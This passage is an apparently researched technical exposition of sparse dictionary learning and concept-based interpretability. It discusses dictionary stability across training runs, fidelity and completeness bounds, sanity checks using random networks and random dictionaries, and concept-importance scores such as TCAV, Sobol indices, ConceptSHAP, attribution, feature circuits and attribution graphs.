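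The restricted dictionaries also did better when the right answer was known. Each test image was a collage of four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as different gems. The test was whether a single concept could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed version. This improvement is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would already be right 56 to 80% of the time.

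The restriction could also exclude real concepts. In the toy example, the direction for "fur" lies in the hull because one photograph shows a dog without grass. If every dog photograph contained grass, any average that included fur would also include grass, and pure fur would be outside the hull. This may be a greater problem for language models, where dozens of features are often active at once. Choi and colleagues tried to include archetypal autoencoders in their comparison but couldn't find settings that worked reliably.

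### Fitting each code separately

Choi and colleagues changed the way the codes are computed. They suspected that runs disagree partly because training adapts the dictionary to the encoder's inaccurate codes. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder and repeats four steps for each batch of activations:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and search for each activation's best non-negative code, with an L1 penalty. The search starts from zero. In each round it shifts the amounts to lower the error, subtracts a little from all of them and sets any negative ones to zero.
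2. Keep the selected concepts and refit their amounts without the penalty. This corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. Find concepts that are active together and have very similar vectors, and add a penalty for that similarity.
4. Keep the codes fixed, adjust the dictionary to lower the error and the similarity penalty, and rescale every vector to length 1.

Steps 1 and 4 are the alternation that NMF uses, applied to small batches. The other two steps proved necessary in practice. On Pythia 160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of 12,288 features dead. Refitting revived all of them but left 3,191 duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed.

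Choi and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right concepts by generating activations of 768 numbers from known dictionaries, with about 60 concepts active at a time. They used 16 settings, combining four dictionary sizes with four degrees of inequality in how often the concepts occur. In the unequal settings, a concept's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The table shows how closely the learned vectors matched the true ones in the extreme settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

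| True concepts | Frequencies | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | Very unequal | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | Equal | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | Very unequal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Ordinary autoencoders generally got worse as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became less equal, although TopK did better with unequal frequencies in the largest dictionary. ConSDL stayed above 0.9 throughout. The artificial data suit it well because every activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of concept vectors.

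Choi and colleagues also kept the dictionaries from ordinary autoencoders fixed and searched for better codes. For the ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 equally common concepts, this raised the correlation between estimated and true amounts from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the dictionary was poor, and the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. So better codes have to come during training, when they can still improve the dictionary.

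On real activations from two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's average agreement was 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL's advantage is therefore mainly in the codes, and in doing well on both measures at once.

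With 12,288 features on Pythia, the method took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK autoencoder, and about 22 times as long to compute the code of a new activation. Searching for codes took up most of the training time. Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters or on larger dictionaries.

### How much of the problem came with scale

Autoencoders share the basic problem with NMF, but in small dictionaries for one class it caused only moderate disagreement.

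Repeated runs agreed less when dictionaries were larger. On CLIP, with about 32 active features, Choi and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features lowered agreement from 0.80 to 0.48 for TopK and from 0.85 to 0.64 for ConSDL. Some of this decline may be due to insufficient training, because the number of images stayed the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that reproducible features take more data than good reconstructions do.

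Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In the comparison on DINOv2, semi-NMF and TopK had the same number of concepts and the same data, yet semi-NMF was far more stable. But its reconstructions were much worse, so the autoencoder's greater accuracy partly made up for its lower stability. The archetypal results suggest that an autoencoder can be stable without losing that accuracy, at least with a few thousand concepts. The dictionaries in all these experiments were far smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which have millions of features and could have an even lower share of reproducible ones.

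A researcher who needs dependable features can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur across runs. In the artificial tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the ground truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. One exception was an autoencoder that selects concept vectors one at a time. In the hardest setting, its vectors had an agreement of 0.60 between runs but matched the true vectors at only 0.19. Its codes had an agreement of only 0.05, so comparing them would have revealed the problem.

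Even perfect agreement between runs doesn't prove that a concept is real. PCA returns the same vectors, apart from their signs, every time it runs on the same data, because its constraints allow no others. A sparse autoencoder could likewise find the same pattern in every run because the pattern is common in the training text, whether or not the model uses it.

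## Are the concepts the model's own

Researchers call a dictionary faithful when it matches what the model computes, but they use the word for three different claims:

- The dictionary rebuilds the activations with little error.
- The model gives nearly the same output when it works from the rebuilt activations.
- The model itself uses these concepts as units of its computation.

In the toy example of fur and grass, the dog on grass has the activation (6, 5, 5, 3), and the dictionary reconstructs it as (6, 5, 4, 4). Suppose the last step of the network computes the score for "dog" as a weighted sum. With the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), both activations give a score of 3, so the error doesn't affect the score. With the weights (1, 1, −2, 0), the error changes the score from 1 to 3. The effect of a reconstruction error therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation.

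If coefficients can be negative, replacing "fur" with "fur plus grass" in a dictionary that also contains "grass" leaves the reconstructed activations, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. So comparing activations or outputs can't show which of the two vectors the model uses.

### Completeness and fidelity in classifiers

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce a classifier's accuracy. They take the dot product of each activation with each concept vector, set low values to zero, and train a small network to turn these concept scores back into activations. The rest of the original classifier then makes its predictions from them. The completeness score is

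(accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

A completeness score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they are enough to match the model's original accuracy. Yeh and colleagues use an extreme example to show why concepts should be judged as a set. Suppose that ten concepts are each present half the time, independently of one another, and that a model's answer depends on whether the number present is odd. Someone who knows whether nine of them are present can still only guess the answer, so any nine concepts have a completeness of 0 and all ten together have a completeness of 1.

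For a classifier that labeled about 90% of film reviews correctly, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the concepts consisted of negative phrases and two of mostly positive ones. Adding phrases from a concept to the test reviews moved the average score in the expected direction, for example from 0.516 to 0.103 for the most negative concept. This is weak evidence that the classifier uses that particular concept, because any competent classifier would give a lower score to a review with a phrase like "wasting my time" added, however it represents the phrase.

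The score has two other weaknesses. Some of the accuracy it measures may come from the small network rather than the concepts. It also compares predictions with the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions, and two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

Yeh and colleagues also trained their concept vectors to raise completeness, and tested them on artificial images where only 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels. Volunteers who looked at the examples for each concept found all five relevant shapes with this method, three with ACE, and just under four with PCA or k-means. Taking the model's output into account evidently helped to leave out shapes that were visible but irrelevant.

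The fidelity measures for ICE avoid both weaknesses, because they rebuild the activations from the dictionary alone and compare the results with the model's own output. However, when Zhang and colleagues checked whether the label stayed the same, they considered only the top five classes as candidates, which makes agreement easier than with all 1,000.

They acknowledge that an explanation with imperfect fidelity will sometimes be wrong about the model. Where accurate explanations are essential, they suggest replacing the original model with the approximate one. The explanation then fits the model in use exactly, but accuracy falls by the 2 to 5% reported earlier.

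### What large dictionaries lose

A language model predicts tokens instead of classes, so researchers replace its activations with reconstructions and measure how much its prediction loss rises. They often convert the result to a scale:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − normal loss),

where "with zeros" means that they set the activations to zero. This scale is flattering. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%. But language models improve slowly with more computing power, so a rise of 0.18 could undo a large part of their training.

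This is why Gao and colleagues, whose GPT-4 dictionary had that score, also gave the comparison mentioned earlier, with a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. What GPT-4 gained from the other 90% may depend partly on what the dictionary leaves out. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one layer, and replacing them at several would probably reduce performance more. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

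Some of the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. When Gao and colleagues kept the same active features but searched for better activation strengths, both the reconstructions and the model's predictions improved. Rare concepts without a feature of their own presumably cause some of the remaining error.

A third part may not consist of missing concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error of autoencoders into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. The researchers trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features. The autoencoder for the nonlinear remainder had a higher error and less interpretable features than the one for the linear part. The researchers suggest that the nonlinear remainder contains fewer unlearned concepts.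 If so, a larger dictionary of the same kind won't remove it, which would fit the limit in Gao and colleagues' formula for the error.

### How the errors limit one another

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, so it would be useful if a low value guaranteed that the output survives. Kůr and colleagues prove when it does. They define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and its reconstruction.
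- The fidelity error is the distance between the model's output and its output from the reconstruction.
- The completeness error is the distance between the model's output and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the code.

They then show that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activation, which gives the upper limit on the fidelity error. The completeness error can't be larger than the fidelity error because rebuilding the activation and running the rest of the network on it is one of the allowed functions.

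In the toy example with the weights (1, 1, −2, 0), L is the length of the weight vector, about 2.45. The reconstruction error over the three photographs is 0.82, so the fidelity error can be at most 2, and it is 1.15. The completeness error is 0 because the three photographs have different codes, so a function could look up the right score for each.

Kůr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to attributions, which divide a prediction into contributions from individual concepts. Each part of fur adds 3 to the toy score and each part of grass subtracts 3. The dog on grass has three parts fur and two parts grass, so the contributions are 9 and −6. They add up to 3, the score from the reconstruction, but the original score is 1. In general,

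attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error,

where the attribution error is the gap between the original output and the sum of the contributions plus a baseline. The additivity error is the gap between that sum and the output from the reconstruction. When the decoder and the rest of the network are both weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, the additivity error is zero. Three common ways to calculate contributions then agree: adding a concept to an empty code, removing it from the full code, and multiplying its amount by the gradient.

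These three rules can fail when concepts interact. Suppose a score is the amount of fur multiplied by the amount of grass, which is 6 for the dog on grass. Adding either concept to an empty code leaves the score at 0, so the contributions sum to 0. Removing either one from the full code lowers the score by 6, so the contributions sum to 12. Both sums differ from the actual score by 6, which is the additivity error. Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper limit for this error, which depends on how sharply the function curves and how large the amounts are.

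They tested the limits on a ResNet50 with PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, using 5, 25 and 50 concepts. All the limits held. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions the classifier was insensitive to. One stage earlier it was about a tenth, because errors at different positions in the image also partly cancelled out. Training new functions to predict the output from the codes reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the dictionaries already used the information in the codes well. But with the nonlinear decoder, the limit on the attribution error was roughly 250 to 700 times too large.

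The limits are therefore of little use in the middle of a deep network. Multiplying the limits for the remaining layers gives a value for L there, but if each of 20 layers could double a change, that value would be about a million. A typical sparse autoencoder for a language model works in the middle of the network, while ICE works just before the final step, where L is easy to calculate.

Even a tight limit applies only to an average over the chosen inputs, so a dictionary can satisfy it and still fail on rare but important inputs. A large reconstruction error also doesn't prove that the output will change. A dictionary made of the individual neurons, with codes that can be negative, has zero reconstruction, fidelity and completeness error, whatever the neurons mean. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

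### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a test of learned concepts should give worse results for it than for a trained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the trained models and on several randomised versions. One version replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, and randomised the other weights. A third used the models' weights from before training.

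A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used them to judge where the features fired. The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

The control points to an explanation. A token normally has the same embedding each time it occurs, so the input already has a simple structure, and random layers can preserve it. For two concept vectors d₁ and d₂ and any table of weights W,

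W(3d₁ + 2d₂) = 3(Wd₁) + 2(Wd₂).

A linear map changes the vectors, but an input made of three parts of one vector and two parts of another keeps those proportions in the new vectors. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small artificial experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make activations easier to describe sparsely. A feature for a particular word in a random network therefore reflects information that the activation carries, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

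Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased towards the later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In randomised models it usually stayed low, which means many features responded to only one or a few tokens. They conclude that good average scores don't guarantee learned features, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

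Some results from other models are more favourable. Feature descriptions for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored clearly better than those for a random version, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Small Pythia models also showed a gap, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the comparison became less informative at larger scale. The comparison also can't be used to assess the loss after replacing activations with reconstructions, because a random model predicts text very badly either way.

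### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoder without changing the language model. They began with artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned vector was above 0.8.

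| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features in a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71%. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the right features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's strict cap on the number of features each activation can use, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

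The 7 to 9% looks less dramatic given how often the features occurred. Their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000, and the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. The result is still a serious problem for anyone looking for rare concepts. It also means that the three weaker designs rebuilt part of the remaining activity with vectors that didn't match the true ones.

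The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. The average similarity between its learned vectors and the true ones was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Choi and colleagues' sparse coding also did well on artificial data, so poor recovery isn't inevitable.

Korznikov and colleagues built three deliberately restricted autoencoders for real activations, where nobody knows the true features. The first has random concept vectors that stay fixed during training. The second has fixed random encoder weights, so training can't change the directions its features detect. In the third, each concept vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features on a middle layer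 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Vectors near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, a language model used a feature's description to predict which texts would activate it. The best handicapped version scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. The detection test measured how well the single most relevant feature indicated, for instance, a review's sentiment or a text's language. The best handicapped version scored 0.69, against 0.72. The editing test changed one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checked that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stayed the same. The best handicapped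 version scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the fully trained version.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. They also suspect that ordinary training relies partly on small adjustments to random vectors. After 5% of training in one run, most of the autoencoder's vectors were still close to their starting directions, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

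The headline comparison somewhat favors the random versions, because it uses the best of the three for each test. Fixed random vectors come close on detection but do badly on editing. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so 0.55 is a poor result. On a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there are weak evidence about the features.

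The vectors that stay near their random start are also less random than the name suggests. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these vectors have a lot of room to learn. Raising the required similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the similarity to such a concept to about 0.31. Under this stricter requirement, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64. Both are still fairly close to 0.72, which supports the criticism of the tests.

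Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. These comparisons covered two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, and each used only three training runs. When detection used five features instead of one on Gemma's middle layer, the fully trained version scored 0.85 and the best handicapped version scored 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test.

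An average score also can't settle whether a particular feature is real. Switching off Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature made their model worse at predicting Arabic script, and neither random networks nor random dictionaries explain that result. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines more doubtful features, those that fire on over 10%, or even over 50%, of tokens. It argues that they reflect meaningful computation, although researchers had suspected that training produced them by accident. Some track a token's position in the text, and others relate to entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Earlier studies had found both kinds of signal in language models, which supports these features more strongly than a good description score would.

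## Which concepts matter to the model's output

A photograph of a St Bernard may show a lot of grass. A dictionary needs a grass vector to rebuild the activation, but as Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out, the classifier might recognise the dog just as well without it. In the toy example, suppose the network's last step gives the four neurons the weights (1, 0, 1, −1). Each part of fur, (2, 1, 0, 0), then adds 2 to the score for "dog", and each part of grass, (0, 1, 2, 2), adds 2 − 2 = 0. The rebuilt activation for the dog on grass contains three parts of fur and two parts of grass, so its score is 6, all from the fur.

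Yeh and colleagues extracted 53 concepts from a classifier for 50 kinds of animals, and a grass concept was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which all live on grassland. An analyst can't tell from a concept's examples whether the concept matters to the model's output, so every method needs an importance score.

### Ways to score a concept

ACE uses the score that Kim and colleagues introduced, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Ghorbani and colleagues describe it as the share of a class's images whose class score rises when one nudges the activation in the direction of the concept:

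TCAV score = (images with a positive derivative along the concept vector) / (all images of the class).

The share measures how often a concept raises the score, not by how much. A concept that raises the score slightly in every image gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in half of them gets 0.5.

According to Fel, Boutin and colleagues, ICE uses the same derivative but cuts the network just before the final step, where a concept has a fixed weight in the class score. The derivative is therefore the same for every image and the share can only be 0 or 1, so concepts have to be ranked by the size of their weights. Multiplying the weight by the amount of the concept gives its contribution to the score of one photograph, such as 3 × 2 = 6 for fur. The general form of this calculation is gradient times input, where the input is the concept's amount.

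Ablation measures a concept's effect on the output without using a gradient. The researcher sets that concept's amount to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records how far the output falls.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, usually an empty code, and increases all the amounts together until they reach their actual values. A concept's score is its amount multiplied by the average gradient along the way.

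CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis. Fel and colleagues chose them because the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and they expected a score based on derivatives to get noisier the further the layer is from the output. They multiply each amount in the code by its own random number between 0 and 1, run the rest of the network, and repeat this many times. The index of concept i is

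Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only the i-th multiplier varies) / (variance when all multipliers vary).

The average covers different settings of the other multipliers, so the index includes the effects that a concept has only in combination with others.

### When either of two concepts is enough

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose that a network is sure it sees a dog if there is enough fur or enough snout, and that its score is

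y = min(1, u₁ + u₂),

where u₁ is the amount of fur and u₂ the amount of snout. A photograph has one part of each, so the sum is 2 and the score is capped at 1.

| Score | Calculation for either concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | y stays at 1 after a small change | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | min(1, 2) − min(1, 1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty code | gradient of 1 for half the path, then 0 | 0.5 |
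| Total Sobol index | (1/30) / (1/18) | 0.6 |

Three of the scores are zero for both concepts, implying that neither matters, yet removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. A zero for the fur correctly indicates that removing the fur alone would not change the label, but it is wrong as a measure of what the network relies on.

Integrated gradients divides the output of 1 equally between the two concepts, but this split depends on the baseline. If the path started from half a part of each concept, their sum would already be 1, so the gradient would be zero along the whole path and both concepts would again score 0. The Sobol indices add up to 1.2 because both include the interaction between fur and snout.

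Yeh and colleagues took another approach with ConceptSHAP, which scores a concept by what it adds to completeness, their measure of how much of the classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce. The contribution of one concept depends on which others are already in the set, so ConceptSHAP averages it over every order in which the concepts could join. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. It is the only score that meets four conditions:

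- The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Two interchangeable concepts get the same score.
- A concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- The score for a weighted sum of two completeness measures is the weighted sum of the separate scores.

In the earlier example where the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd, only the last of the ten concepts added contributes anything. Each concept is last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.1. TCAV would probably miss all ten, because raising any one of them pushes the output up in half of the cases and down in the other half. That gives each a TCAV score of about 0.5, which a meaningless direction might also get.

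ConceptSHAP doesn't measure how much a concept changes the output. Of the two negative concepts in the film reviews, one lowered the average score to 0.103 and had a ConceptSHAP value of 0.280, while the other lowered the score only to 0.364 but had a value of 0.306. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the weaker concept helps to recognise mildly negative reviews that the stronger one misses. The values for all four concepts should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but they add up to 0.90, so they are presumably approximate. An exact calculation needs the completeness of every subset of concepts, and there are 16 subsets for four concepts and over 33 million for 25.

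### Removing concepts to test the scores

If an importance score is right, removing the concepts it ranks highest should reduce the network's accuracy the most. Ghorbani and colleagues split 1,000 validation images from their 100 classes into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. With only those five concepts present, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Because removing any part of an image does some damage, they also ran the test with the concepts in random and reversed order.

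They then scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image, ignoring their usual arrangement. For 20 classes, including "zebra", the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. For over half of the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Some of the concepts are apparently enough for the network to recognize the class, which is stronger evidence of their importance than the damage from removing them.

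CRAFT's test removes concepts from the code instead of masking pixels, which would leave holes in the image. Fel and colleagues recorded how the class score changed as they deleted concepts from the full code, most important first, and as they inserted them into an empty one. On more than 100,000 images, the score fell faster during deletion and rose faster during insertion when they ordered concepts by Sobol indices than when they used TCAV. However, TCAV is a weak baseline near the output, because the derivative hardly varies between images there and TCAV therefore can't rank concepts by the size of their effect.

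### Why the last layer is a special case

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared eight importance scores at four depths of a ResNet50. They used deletion, insertion and a third test, μFidelity, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of each group's importance scores. The scores did better on all three tests at layers nearer the output. They proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ablation and RISE get the best possible result on every test at the last layer. RISE scores a concept by keeping it in full, scaling the others at random and averaging the output.

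The proof rests on the fact that the class score is a weighted sum of the neurons at this point. If w is the list of weights and b a constant, then

y = b + u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w).

Each concept contributes a term, uᵢ(vᵢ · w), and removing the concept lowers the output by exactly that term, whatever else is in the code. All four scores rank the concepts by these terms. For μFidelity, the output falls by the sum of the removed terms, so the correlation is exactly 1. The additivity error in Kůr and colleagues' bound is also zero in this case.

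CRAFT's own score, the Sobol index, is not among the four. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 2 and −4, for a total of 3. Deleting them in that order gives scores of −2, −4 and 0, which is the lowest possible curve. With a weighted sum, the Sobol indices are proportional to the squares of the contributions, 25, 4 and 16, so they rank the −4 ahead of the 2. Deleting in this order gives −2, 2 and 0. The index measures the size of an effect but not its sign, so it can rank evidence against a class above evidence for it. The plain gradient also fails, because it ignores how much of each concept is present.

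The theorems assume the dictionary has already been chosen. In the previous section's example, the weights (1, 1, −2, 0) made each part of fur worth 3 and each part of grass worth −3, so the dog in close-up gets 12 from four parts of fur. If coefficients can be negative, the same activation is also four parts of "fur plus grass" minus four parts of grass. The mixture is worth 3 − 3 = 0, so all 12 come from the negative amount of grass. The four scores are optimal for both dictionaries, but the two dictionaries lead to opposite explanations of why the network recognised the dog.

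With a sound importance score for each image, Fel, Boutin and colleagues could also examine how importance varies within a class, which a single score for the whole class would hide. They call a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one in an image, and reliable if the classifier is usually right about those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important concept, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

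Deeper in the network, a concept's effect can depend on the others, and the proof no longer applies. Consider the score

y = min(1, u₁ + u₂) + 0.3u₃

for a photograph with one part of each concept. The best single concept to remove is the third, which lowers the score by 0.3, while removing the first or second alone does nothing. But the best pair to remove is the first and second, which lowers the score by 1. A ranking has to put one concept at the top, so no ranking can be best both for removing one concept and for removing two. With a weighted sum this conflict can't arise, because the best pair always includes the best single concept.

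Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have many such layers between them and the output, so none of the four scores keeps its guarantee.

### Finding the few features that matter

A language model's dictionary also makes ablation expensive, because each feature needs a separate run of the model at each token where it is active. With 300 active features on each of 15 tokens, that means 4,500 runs for one short prompt. Templeton and colleagues therefore used a shortcut that they call attribution. They chose two possible next tokens, A and B, and calculated

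attribution of feature i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · gradient of (LA − LB)).

Here fᵢ is the feature's amount, dᵢ is its concept vector, and LA and LB are the model's raw scores for the two tokens. The gradient is with respect to the activation, so one calculation works for every feature. This is again gradient times input, which is provably optimal at the last layer of a classifier, but that proof doesn't hold here.

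*Scaling Monosemanticity* checked attribution by ablating every active feature in its case studies, and found a correlation of 0.8 between a feature's attribution and the effect of ablating it. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the paper compared "Sacramento", the right answer, with "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like steps in the reasoning from the player to the city.

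Activation strength would have been a poor guide to these features. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. As in the photograph of the St Bernard, a concept can be present without being important, but here an analyst who confused the two would miss most of the relevant features.

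A second prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect, which is expected if attribution identifies what this particular answer requires. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, it found only features of the input or the output, with no interesting steps between them.

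The agreement with ablation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures can miss the same features. If two features each carry enough information about California, both measures may score each of them near zero, as with fur and snout. The measures would then agree even though both had missed the features.

### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended the calculation from single features to networks of features across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention and MLP layer of Pythia 70M, a small language model. They then studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

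Their importance score compares two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the singular prompt but give one feature the amount it has on the plural prompt, then record the change in

m = log P("are") − log P("is").

This change is the feature's indirect effect. When the baseline is a second prompt instead of zero, features common to both prompts, such as those for teaching, are assigned no effect.

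Calculating every effect directly would take too long, so they tested two estimates. The faster one multiplies the gradient by the difference in the feature's amount. It was accurate for most of the model but underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The other, integrated gradients with ten steps, was considerably more accurate there. These layers are the furthest from the output, where Fel and colleagues had predicted derivatives would be least reliable. However, Fel and colleagues were concerned about noise, whereas these errors are mostly underestimates.

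A circuit consists of the features with large effects and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues also include error nodes, which hold the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m for an empty circuit) / (m for the full model − m for an empty circuit).

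A circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of the model's performance on new sentences, whereas fewer than 100 nodes explained most of it in the other circuit. Removing a few of those nodes from the full model destroyed its performance on the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

The comparison favours features because an error node is a whole vector and can hold much more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing the ones for the attention and MLP layers did less harm. The faithfulness figures also start from layer 2, because features in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words, which differ in the new sentences.

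For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they kept only the strongest nodes so that people could label them all. In the resulting circuit of 86 nodes, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb. The model then moves the information about the subject to the end of that clause, where it helps to select the verb form. This account is plausible, but a circuit small enough to read can leave out much of what explains the behaviour. This one has a faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the model's performance comes from outside it.

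### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the weighted sum that makes importance easy to calculate by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

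For a given prompt, they also fix the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the activations. Both keep the values they had when the model processed that prompt. Before its threshold applies, each feature's value is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and error nodes. An earlier feature contributes its amount multiplied by a weight, as at the last layer of a classifier.

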